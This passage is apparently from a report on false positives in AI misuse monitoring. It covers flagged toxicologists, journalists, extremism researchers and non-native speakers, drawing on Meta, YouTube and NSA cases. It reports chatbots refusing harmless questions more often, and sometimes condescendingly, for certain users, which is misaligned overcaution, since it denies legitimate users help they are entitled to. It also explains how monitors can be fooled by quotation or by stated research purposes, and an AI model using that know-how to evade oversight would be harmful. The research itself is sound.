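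An expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder anonymously that the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the same help that colleagues in the United States and Europe get. Koblentz said it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions. An honest virologist in an unsupported region would presumably fail those checks because of their location alone.

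### Error rates when nobody knows the purpose

Bao and colleagues could estimate their classifier's false positive rate using abstracts from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because any detection of ChatGPT in them was almost certainly wrong. The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of these abstracts, depending on the preprint server and on whether the authors' country had legal access to ChatGPT. There is no comparable set of virologists known to be harmless.

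Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 scientists and flags 20. After investigating, staff establish that three are attackers and five are legitimate, but they can't tell which the other 12 are. For simplicity, assume that the monitor missed no attackers.

| Treatment of the 12 undecided cases | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as legitimate | 15% | 1.7% |
| Count them as attackers | 75% | 0.5% |
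| Leave them out | 38% | 0.5% |

Leaving out the 12 scientists whose purpose is unknown produces the same false positive rate as assuming that all of them are guilty, even though it seems the most neutral choice. Alfano and colleagues similarly excluded passages that their labelling model could not classify.

If each of Anthropic's five biology cases counts as one flag, all five flags are undecided, so precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a ban counted as correct whenever the user had violated the regional policy, all five bans would be correct, and the published error rate would be zero even if all five scientists were working on vaccines and painkillers.

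## Journalists and others who describe harm in order to report it

A journalist who covers an extremist group usually publishes the result, so readers can see why the journalist studied the group's propaganda. But a monitor has to flag or clear the journalist earlier, while the journalist is still gathering material. The same applies to a lawyer preparing evidence of war crimes, a researcher who studies extremism, or a social worker writing up a case of child abuse.

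Monitors face two separate difficulties with requests from people who report on harm. The first is telling whether a user is mentioning a claim or endorsing it. Someone who writes "the leaflet calls voting a sin" mentions the claim, while someone who writes "voting is a sin" endorses it. A careful reader can usually tell the difference from the text. The second, which also arises with toxicologists, is telling whether a user is investigating harm or planning it. A reporter and an extremist group's treasurer may both ask how such groups move money.

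### One leaflet, four senders

Suppose reporters and recruiters paste the same 480-word extremist leaflet into a chatbot, and each adds about 20 words of their own.

| Sender | What the sender adds | Monitor that detects the topic | Monitor that reads the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Mentions a news story and asks which techniques the leaflet uses on young readers | Flags | Clears, correctly |
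| Careless recruiter | Asks for a friendlier version to hand out | Flags | Flags, correctly |
| Reporter on a deadline | Asks only for a translation | Flags | Has to guess |
| Careful recruiter | Copies the first reporter's question word for word | Flags | Clears, wrongly |

The topic detector flags everyone because the leaflet makes up 96% of each message. If an embedding were the average of a text's words, with the leaflet's words at (1, 0) and the reporter's at (0, 1), the first reporter's message would be (0.96, 0.04). Its cosine similarity to the bare leaflet would be 0.96 / √(0.96² + 0.04²), or 0.999. Real embeddings also depend on grammar and word order, so the reporter's sentence may have more effect than it does in this example, but a long quotation will probably still determine most of the embedding.

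Clio summarizes what a user wanted before it computes the embedding, so it should handle the first reporter's request better. The summary can't help the reporter on a deadline, who gave no reason for wanting the translation.

### How often models mistake quotation for endorsement

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the first kind of error on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims, often by repeating them. GPT-4, the best model they tested, labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Two versions of Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, labelled about a fifth of the replies to hate speech as harmful.

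These models are old, and current ones may do better, but their mistakes matter for news reporters, who are trained to quote exactly and leave denunciation to others. When replies to misinformation contained quotation marks, GPT-4 mislabelled 25% of them, compared with 9.8% of the other replies, although the percentages suggest that only about 20 replies contained quotation marks. The models made fewer mistakes when the writer denounced the claim with words like "lying" or "fake news".

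GPT-4's error rate also varied with the target of the hatred. It mislabelled 12% of replies that countered hatred of Jewish people and 1% of those that countered hatred of women.

Much of this error was avoidable. When the researchers explained the difference between using and mentioning words, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it mislabelled only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech. The share of real hate speech it caught fell from 80% to 78%. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can also use quotation to hide their intentions, as the careful recruiter does.

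Newer models still have trouble with quotation. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models on one rule at a time. The first rule covered offensive wording, except for mild, joking or quoted uses. On a set of social-media comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke this rule, but it flagged so many harmless ones that it agreed with the reference labels on only 63% of all comments. The second rule covered the commenter's harmful intent, and GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the comments that broke it. A monitor with both weaknesses would tend to flag a reporter for quoting a slur and miss a recruiter who writes politely.

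The researchers produced the reference labels by applying fixed cut-offs to ratings from another model, GPT-4.1. Human annotators who checked a sample substantially agreed with the labels. On real conversations between users and chatbots, which are closer to what AI providers monitor, GPT-5.2 did better and caught 73% of the cases of harmful intent, while Gemini caught 16%.

*Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in the text used to train language models, shows that this can lower precision. At best, about half of the texts its models returned as extremist turned out to be extremist when the researchers read them closely. The results contained no jihadist texts but did include a news story about a jihadist attack.

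### A newspaper's report on the Taliban

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper based in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools and colleges for girls and women would reopen in March. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the post for praising a terrorist organisation.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) how Meta removed a newspaper's Facebook post. A user started to report the post but never finished, which still triggered a classifier that marked it as a possible violation. An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed it the same day. Meta also gave the newspaper's page and its administrator one standard strike and one severe strike each. The administrator couldn't publish anything new for three days, and couldn't broadcast live or use advertising tools for a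 longer period. In the terms used for AI services, Meta refused the content and restricted the account but did not ban it.

The administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal. The post then joined a queue of possible mistakes, but nobody reviewed it because Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue and its software ranked other posts higher. Meta restored the post 36 days after removing it, once the Board had chosen the case. It also reversed the strikes, but the administrator had already served part of the penalty.

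The queue matters because most people don't appeal. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that in the first three months of 2020, Facebook restored content it had removed as terrorist propaganda, 22,900 pieces after an appeal and 199,200 without one.

Meta's rules allowed news reporting about terrorist groups, even when the report included praise. But under its internal guidance, reviewers had to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" such a group, which a report about reopening schools arguably does. The guidance didn't define reporting, and when a user's intention was unclear, reviewers had to remove the post by default. Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, to reduce bias and inconsistency.

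That concern is fair, because a reviewer who guesses at a user's motives may base the guess on the user's name or religion. In practice, though, the policy disadvantages people who write neutrally. The Board noted that journalists may avoid the overt condemnation that reviewers look for. Such condemnation also helped Gligorić's models recognise counterspeech.

Two people who could read the post agreed with the classifier, so the classifier was not solely at fault. Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers apply a rule that requires them to ignore a post's purpose.

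The Board also warned that people who regularly comment on terrorist groups run a higher risk of severe account penalties. Strikes add up just as flags on an AI account do. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta accepted two of the Board's seven recommendations in full, including clearer guidance to reviewers on news reporting. It was still assessing the others, among them a narrower definition of praise and more reviewers for the queue.

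### Syrian war footage on YouTube

YouTube made similar errors on a much larger scale. In 2017 it began using machine learning to find videos that broke its rules on graphic violence and violent extremism. Syrians had been posting footage of air strikes, executions and chemical attacks. Much of this looked like propaganda to a system trained on extremist videos. VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* notes that some of the affected groups existed to catalogue extremist content as evidence.

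Many uploaders lost whole channels, which amounts to a ban. Hadi al-Khatib, a co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, told The New Arab that YouTube had shut about 180 Syria-related channels since that June. Others lost individual videos. One of them, O'Brien, received two strikes and lost footage that had been used as evidence in a trial, according to Middle East Eye's *YouTube admits 'wrong call' over deletion of Syrian war crime videos*. YouTube told the outlet that its software only flagged videos and that trained staff made the decisions. If so, human reviewers again missed the mistakes.

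Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that had become unavailable by May 2019, including 381 that showed air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Syrian Archive and the human-rights group WITNESS jointly published the count. Human Rights Watch reports that by June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's collection (21%) were offline. In a sister archive for Yemen, the figure was 14%.

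These percentages aren't error rates, because they include videos that the uploaders deleted or made private themselves, and YouTube may have been right to remove some of the others. But they presumably leave out videos that YouTube removed and later put back. Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, had helped to get 650,357 items reinstated by 2020. That number is hard to explain unless a large share of the removals were mistakes.

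Whether YouTube restored a video depended heavily on who could ask. It restored the account of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that documented the abuses of the Islamic State. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that the channel of the citizen journalist Al-Mutez Billah stayed offline because the Islamic State had executed him for his reporting three years before YouTube's software erased his work. Taipei Times (2020) reported that YouTube restored 17 videos by another uploader, Razzouk, who hadn't appealed, after the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account.

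Platforms sometimes remove human-rights footage for reasons other than its topic. In October 2025 YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human-rights organisations, along with more than 700 videos. The Express Tribune (2025) linked the deletions to US sanctions. A better classifier would not have prevented them, because the reported reason was who owned the channels rather than what the videos showed.

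### The bureau chief who travelled like a courier

Journalists can also resemble the people they report on in their contacts and movements. The Intercept (2015) published slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about SKYNET, a programme that analysed phone metadata. Metadata records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The analysts started with a handful of phones belonging to al-Qaeda couriers and searched for other phones used in similar ways. Suspicious signs included overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls.

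In one experiment the analysts used 55 million phone records from Pakistan. The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was apparently Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slides listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies, and as an employee of Al Jazeera.

This method compares phone habits in the same way that text-similarity methods compare words. A courier travels to meet people in hiding, and so does a reporter who wants to interview them. The Committee to Protect Journalists likewise said that the data appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources.

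The slides reported that the NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring people under surveillance, and presented this 4.2% overlap as a sign that the programme was on the right track. This is a weak test of the method, because some of the other 479 may have been couriers nobody knew about and the 21 weren't necessarily guilty. If analysts check a monitor against a list of earlier suspects, any innocent person on the list whom it flags counts as a success.

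Zaidan may be an example, because he already had a watch-list number when SKYNET picked him out. The case doesn't show that SKYNET created the suspicion against him, and the slides don't include the source of that suspicion. He later sued, believing that the United States had put him on a kill list. A federal court found his allegations too speculative (Midpage, 2018), but its decision didn't settle whether the label was correct.

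It made sense to watch the journalist Ahmad Zaidan even if he was innocent, because following him could have led to an attacker. In a 2010 letter, bin Laden worried that someone might be tracking journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera".

### Child-protection staff

Why someone posts an image matters much less when the image shows child sexual abuse. Human Rights Watch explains that merely possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so companies can remove them without examining context or intent. Companies identify copies of known images using hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files.

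The method still depends on someone classifying the original correctly. One child-protection worker told Human Rights Watch that the US clearinghouse for such reports had sometimes added hashes of material that didn't meet the definition, and had at times wrongly notified the police. This is one person's account, without numbers, but such a mistake could put an innocent person under investigation.

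Written descriptions are different, because social workers, police officers and lawyers have to write about abuse to do their jobs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrails, models that screen text for AI systems, with a blocklist that rejects any text containing certain sexual words. Two of the three agreed moderately well with the blocklist, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Texts containing sexual words are often sexual, so this doesn't prove that the guardrails ignore context. But a guardrail that worked like the blocklist would reject most case notes about abuse.

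Meta removed an 11-minute documentary by Voice of America's Urdu service about a man who had abused and murdered about 100 children in Pakistan in the 1990s. TechCrunch reported that the video showed old newspaper clippings with the victims' faces. A documentary can identify a child without endorsing anything, so even a monitor that perfectly distinguished mention from endorsement wouldn't settle whether to remove it. The Oversight Board overturned the removal.

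### What carries over to private chats

There appears to be no published count of how often AI chat services refuse, flag or ban journalists, extremism researchers, child-protection staff, lawyers or novelists. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes the nearest evidence on political writing, an Oversight Board study. In that study, Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticising China's leader or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. This finding matters for free speech, but it concerns refusals to criticise rulers, not flags on people who report harm.

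Some extremism researchers imitate attackers on purpose. For *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, analysts played users at various stages of radicalisation in 180 tests. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reported that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as people planning attacks. A monitor that flagged these conversations would classify the text correctly but wrongly identify the researchers as potential attackers. Both projects studied the chatbots' answers, so we can't learn from them whether any accounts were flagged.

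Saying that a question is for research can't settle the matter. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that tested 27 models, found that they gave usable information more often when the same question came with a research purpose, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*

The findings about quotation probably apply best to AI misuse monitoring, because AI providers also use language models as classifiers and some of the tests used real chatbot conversations. The Taliban case is a warning about human review. Reviewers in that case could see that the post came from a newspaper's page and linked to a full article. They would see neither in a freelance reporter's chat account, so acting by default whenever intent is unclear would affect more people.

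The Syrian Archive could count missing videos because they had once been public and it had kept copies. Outsiders can't scrutinize misuse monitoring this way because they can't see which private chats a provider has flagged.

An extremist leaflet reproduced in a newspaper may still win recruits, even if the article condemns it, but a leaflet pasted into a private chat reaches no new readers. The risk in the chat depends mainly on the answer. An account of the leaflet's techniques gives a recruiter little that is ready to use, while a friendlier version of the leaflet can be printed as it is. A monitor that gave more weight to the answer than to the pasted text could avoid flagging many reporters with little downside, although translations would remain difficult to judge.

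Researchers could find out how much weight current monitors give to the pasted text by sending the same leaflet with each request in the table. If a service refused all the requests equally often, it would be reacting to the leaflet and not to what the user wanted done with it.

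## Non-native speakers and users of other languages and dialects

Monitors flag toxicologists and journalists for their topics. A monitor may also flag people for how they write if they use a second language, a dialect or a language in which the monitor's developers rarely tested it. A toxicologist with limited English, for example, can face both problems.

### Three routes to a misreading

A classifier will score questions less reliably in a language for which it has little training data. For example, it might have been trained on thousands of medical questions in English but only a few dozen in Georgian.

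Words with several meanings cause errors when a keyword list, a written rule or a summary treats them as having only one. For example, *Gift* means poison in German, so a keyword list that covered German could flag an English speaker who asks for gift ideas.

Harmless phrasing can also resemble flagged text. A toxicologist who is fluent in English may ask about the lethal dose of oleander in adults, while a colleague with a smaller vocabulary asks how much oleander kills a man, which sounds more like a poisoner's question. Such wording can mislead the people who label the training examples, and it can also distort the score or embedding that the monitor computes.

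These errors can cause over-flagging (flagging legitimate requests), under-flagging (missing harmful ones) or both. Suppose a classifier flags every request that scores above 0.5. In a well-covered language, legitimate requests average 0.3 and harmful ones 0.7. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows what happens if the scores become noisier or shift.

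| How the user writes | Effect on scores | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a well-covered language | None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| In a language with little training data | Standard deviation doubles to 0.2 | 16% | 16% |
| In a dialect that resembles flagged text | Every score rises by 0.1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| In a language whose alarming phrases the classifier overlooks | Every score falls by 0.1 | 0.1% | 16% |

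A provider could correct the dialect's scores by raising the threshold for that dialect to 0.6, which would bring both error rates back to 2.3%. With the noisy scores, raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the wrong flags to 2.3%, but the classifier would then miss half of the harmful requests, and no other threshold would correct the scores either.

### Tweets in African American English

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examines African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The researchers trained classifiers on two sets of tweets that paid workers had labelled for offensive language, and used a separate model to infer each tweet's dialect from its words.

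One classifier wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English. Of the tweets that workers had labelled offensive or hateful, it passed only 1.1% of those in AAE as harmless, compared with 7.9% of those in white-aligned English. One would expect both differences if the dialect raised a tweet's score whether or not it was offensive.

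The classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94% compared with 87.5%. Most training tweets, especially those in AAE, were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that called nearly all AAE tweets offensive would usually agree with the labels. A company that checked only accuracy could conclude that its system worked better for AAE speakers.

The 46% figure probably overstates the problem for everyday tweets, because the people who built that training set searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database. On a broader collection of tweets, the same classifier gave AAE tweets an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. When the researchers grouped tweets by the author's self-reported race, the averages were 20% for African Americans and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap makes sense if the classifier reacts to wording, since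 many African Americans don't always write in AAE.

Similarly, the commercial tool Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

Sap and colleagues traced part of the problem to the labels. They asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Workers who weren't told the dialect thought 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33% for workers who were told. Some of those told may have given milder ratings to avoid appearing prejudiced. But if the original labels were too harsh, the 46% figure leaves out some wrong flags, because flagging a harmless tweet that a worker had mislabelled as offensive counted as a correct detection.

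*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to recognise toxic tweets while being discouraged from relying on signs of AAE. The paper reports substantially fewer false positives on AAE and almost no loss in performance. Developers have therefore known for years that they can avoid part of this error.

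### Commercial moderation services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services had fixed such problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They describe OpenAI's service as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT, so this audit is more relevant to AI providers than the Twitter studies are.

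The researchers examined 928 harmless texts that the services had wrongly flagged and recorded the likely reason. Dialect accounted for 7% of these errors at OpenAI and Amazon, 6% at Microsoft, 5% at Perspective and 1% at Google. Neutral sentences that named a group, such as Muslims or gay people, accounted for between 6% and 27%. Another 10% of OpenAI's errors involved slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed.

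These shares don't measure how often the services flag dialect speakers, so they don't necessarily show progress since 2019. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless texts are in a dialect, and a service wrongly flags 10 of them and 133 of the other 980. Dialect texts then make up only 7% of the errors, even though the service flags half of them and 14% of the rest.

The same service could over-flag one kind of text and under-flag another. On short posts with explicit language, Perspective flagged 42% of the harmless ones and missed 21% of the hateful ones. On a partly machine-written collection of hate speech without slurs, it flagged 1% of the harmless texts and missed 75% of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too heavily on words that name a group. When the researchers replaced a word for a majority group with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences, the hate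 score rose by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in these tests.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 shows that moderation can make opposite errors in two languages. Meta commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) after the Oversight Board called for one. BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined internal data, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions.

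It found more over-flagging per user in Arabic and more under-flagging in Hebrew, although both errors occurred in both languages. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Meta's own systems therefore detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. Without a classifier, Hebrew speakers had one fewer source of wrong flags but also less protection from posts inciting violence.

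BSR suggests that the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. The classifier learned from reviewers' decisions, so if a reviewer misread a Palestinian expression, the classifier could learn to flag that expression.

The number of cases also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers for either language. When Meta wrongly removed a post, the user's account received a strike, which could make their other posts harder to find. The strike stayed if the user didn't appeal.

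Meta's search stopped showing the hashtag #AlAqsa after a contractor's employee mistakenly added it to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Language was only one cause. Because Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians are more likely to mention organisations that Meta bans, and Meta severely punishes praise of such organisations. Better Arabic classifiers would not change that rule. The review found no intentional bias, but found that Meta's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

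The review also gives no error rates, because BSR judged the internal data unfit for detailed publication. Nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules. The review is therefore good evidence that both kinds of error happened, but weaker evidence of how much they differed.

In November 2024 Meta introduced a system that detects a post's Arabic dialect and sends the post to moderators likely to understand it. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) says it expects this to reduce errors, but gives no figures. The change improves human review directly, and could later help the classifier if the reviewers' decisions become better training data. Meta also decided not to pursue more specific explanations for the strikes that still lack them.

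### "Shaheed"

Many languages have borrowed the Arabic word *shaheed*. It can mean a martyr, but people also use it for someone who died in an accident or a civilian killed in a war, and as a first name or surname. Until 2024, Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's unpublished list of dangerous individuals. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

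The Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) gives examples of posts that Meta would have removed for referring to a listed person as "shaheed". One is a complaint about the state of a local road that is named after a listed person and has the word in its name. Another is a human-rights defender's report that a government had executed a listed person without trial. Meta's usual exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion did not apply to "shaheed". Each removal brought a severe strike, and repeated strikes could lead to the suspension or loss of an account.

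The rule itself causes this error. Even a classifier that understood the complaint about the road would have removed it under Meta's instructions, and Meta would have counted the removal as correct in its accuracy figures. Anthropic counts false positives by scope, so it likewise counts flags on toxicologists as correct when their work falls within that scope. The Board adds that the ban also encouraged removals the rule did not require, such as that of a family's tribute to a relative killed in a terrorist attack, which was removed because it also named the attackers.

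The Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the rest described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or organisation. The study is evidence of how people normally use the word, but the researchers saw only posts that were still online, so they couldn't tell how many of Meta's removals were wrong.

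Some experts and groups the Board consulted feared that allowing the word would gradually make terrorism seem normal. The Board accepted that people sometimes use the word to glorify killers. But it concluded that a ban's harm to ordinary speech was greater, especially since Meta would still remove posts that glorify violence in other ways.

Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) records that the company accepted the main recommendation in July 2024, after testing new guidance on real posts. Meta said it would remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or includes one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. The Oversight Board welcomed the end of what had effectively been a blanket ban. Meta declined to publish the accuracy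 of its classifiers by language or region, so outsiders can't check how much the change has helped Arabic speakers.

### Essays by non-native writers

Text classifiers can also penalise a limited vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven tools designed to detect AI-written text on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13).

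The detectors almost always classified the American essays correctly. On average, they wrongly attributed 61% of the TOEFL essays to AI, according to Liang's later account, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

The likely reason is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model assigns the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

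perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Perplexity is higher when the words in a text are less probable. If every word has a probability of 1 in 50, for example, the perplexity is 50. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people who know fewer words. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the essays' word choices. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now written part of the text. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. These tests are stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the TOEFL writers and the American pupils differed in more than vocabulary.

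The detectors also tended to make mistakes on the same essays. All seven wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (20%). If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most 0.61⁷, or about 3%. A second detector would not have protected those 18 writers, and a second misuse monitor might not help a non-native speaker either if it reacts to the same wording.

These figures don't show how often AI providers wrongly flag non-native speakers. They describe 2023 tools that judged authorship, not harm, and none of the public descriptions of misuse monitors mentions perplexity.

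### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Two studies from 2024 tested whether chatbots refuse some users more than others. Both put a short description of an invented user before each question and used models that have since been replaced.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Claude refused almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no description. The other two models refused no more often with that description than without one. All three, however, answered fewer of the questions about misconceptions correctly for non-native speakers.

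Since the questions were harmless, the extra refusals were presumably mistakes, but only some look like suspicion of misuse. Claude told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the researchers read its refusals to less educated users, they found condescending or mocking language in 44%. But Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including weapons, drugs and nuclear power, though it answered the same questions for other users. That looks more like suspicion, which a scientist in an unsupported region may already face because of their location.

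The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions may have resembled caricatures and so exaggerated the effect. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show how the models treated questions in other languages.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, with self-introductions that ChatGPT had written. The model refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often from women than from men, from younger users than from older ones, and from Asian-Americans than from other ethnic groups.

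Some of those differences between groups may come from details in the introductions rather than from the identities themselves. When Li and colleagues wrote a second set of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of dangerous requests changed significantly.

The political results are more reliable because they did not change significantly with a second set of introductions. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of conservative requests from users who described themselves as liberal and 44% of those from conservatives. It refused 68% of liberal requests from conservatives and 40% of those from liberals.

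Real users rarely begin a question with a biography, but both groups of researchers note that ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about users across conversations, so a detail mentioned weeks ago could have a similar effect.

### Clio's results by language

Clio's summaries could help people whose phrasing is unusual. If the two toxicologists' questions about oleander both become "the user asks about the toxicity of oleander", the clumsier English no longer matters. But if the model misunderstands a word, its summary will carry the mistake into the embedding. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's summaries may misinterpret slang and miss sarcasm.

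Researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations in 15 languages, with about 1,300 harmless ones in each. It put 95.4% of the English conversations in the right broad category, 93.9% of the Arabic ones and 92.7% of the Georgian ones, the lowest figure. The researchers describe this performance as consistent, but Clio's error rate was about 1.6 times as high in Georgian (7.3%) as in English (4.6%).

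The results are still encouraging for people who write in other standard languages. They are less informative about people who write in a dialect, mix languages or make a learner's mistakes, because Claude wrote the test conversations, probably fluently. The paper doesn't break down results by language for concerning topics, where Clio was less accurate. It also doesn't compare Clio with a version that skips the summary, so it can't show how much summarising helps.

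Language can affect who is flagged even when the summaries are accurate. Tamkin and colleagues found that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than others to be about caring for elderly people. If a provider scrutinized a cluster about medication for frail patients, it could burden Japanese speakers more than others, even if none of its rules mentioned Japanese.

Anthropic's classifiers also under-flagged some text that involved more than one language. They often missed translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

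### From misread text to flagged accounts

None of these studies counted misuse flags on AI accounts by language or dialect. The Twitter and moderation studies measured how systems classified posts, and the chatbot studies measured refusals. Meta's strikes are the closest parallel, but BSR published no figures for them. The claim that non-native speakers and dialect users are more likely to have their AI accounts flagged is therefore an inference.

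The inference is plausible because counting flags magnifies small differences in error rates. If clumsy phrasing doubled the error rate for the specialist in the earlier example, their chance of reaching the five-flag limit in a month would rise from 5.3% to 37%.

It could also be wrong for some or all languages. Recent language models may be much better at interpreting imperfect English than the 2019 classifiers or 2023 detectors were. A monitor that fails to detect alarming phrases in a language would flag speakers of that language less often, including attackers.

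Anthropic could check this without much new work. Clio can record the language of each conversation, so the researchers could repeat their comparison of flag rates and concern scores for each language. People fluent in each language would have to check a sample, because the model that assigns the concern scores could misread the same phrases that the classifiers do.

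## What fraud detection shows about unequal errors

Like misuse monitors, welfare offices and tax authorities search large populations for a few offenders, often by looking for people who resemble those they caught before. Researchers, journalists and government auditors have examined several of these fraud systems group by group. Nobody appears to have done this publicly for a misuse monitor.

Researchers who study unequal errors in fraud detection mostly look for disparate impact. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the term for a penalty policy that has an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on a group. She calls this a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. So a gap in error rates is evidence about fairness, but people still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

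The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal of 2019 involved a more direct use of group membership. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes a damaging campaign against parents who received benefits. Officials used a machine-learning model to choose some of the parents to investigate, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using income and whether a person was a Dutch national. Two parents with identical finances could therefore get different scores because only one was Dutch. This is disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their group. The authorities abandoned the model after the scandal, and it remains unclear how large a part it played.

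### Proxies, labels and feedback

Deleting nationality from a model's inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because other inputs, such as language, may be proxies that tend to reveal it.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model drew on 315 variables, including age, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and about 20 measures of language. It combined 500 decision trees, each sorting people with up to nine questions.

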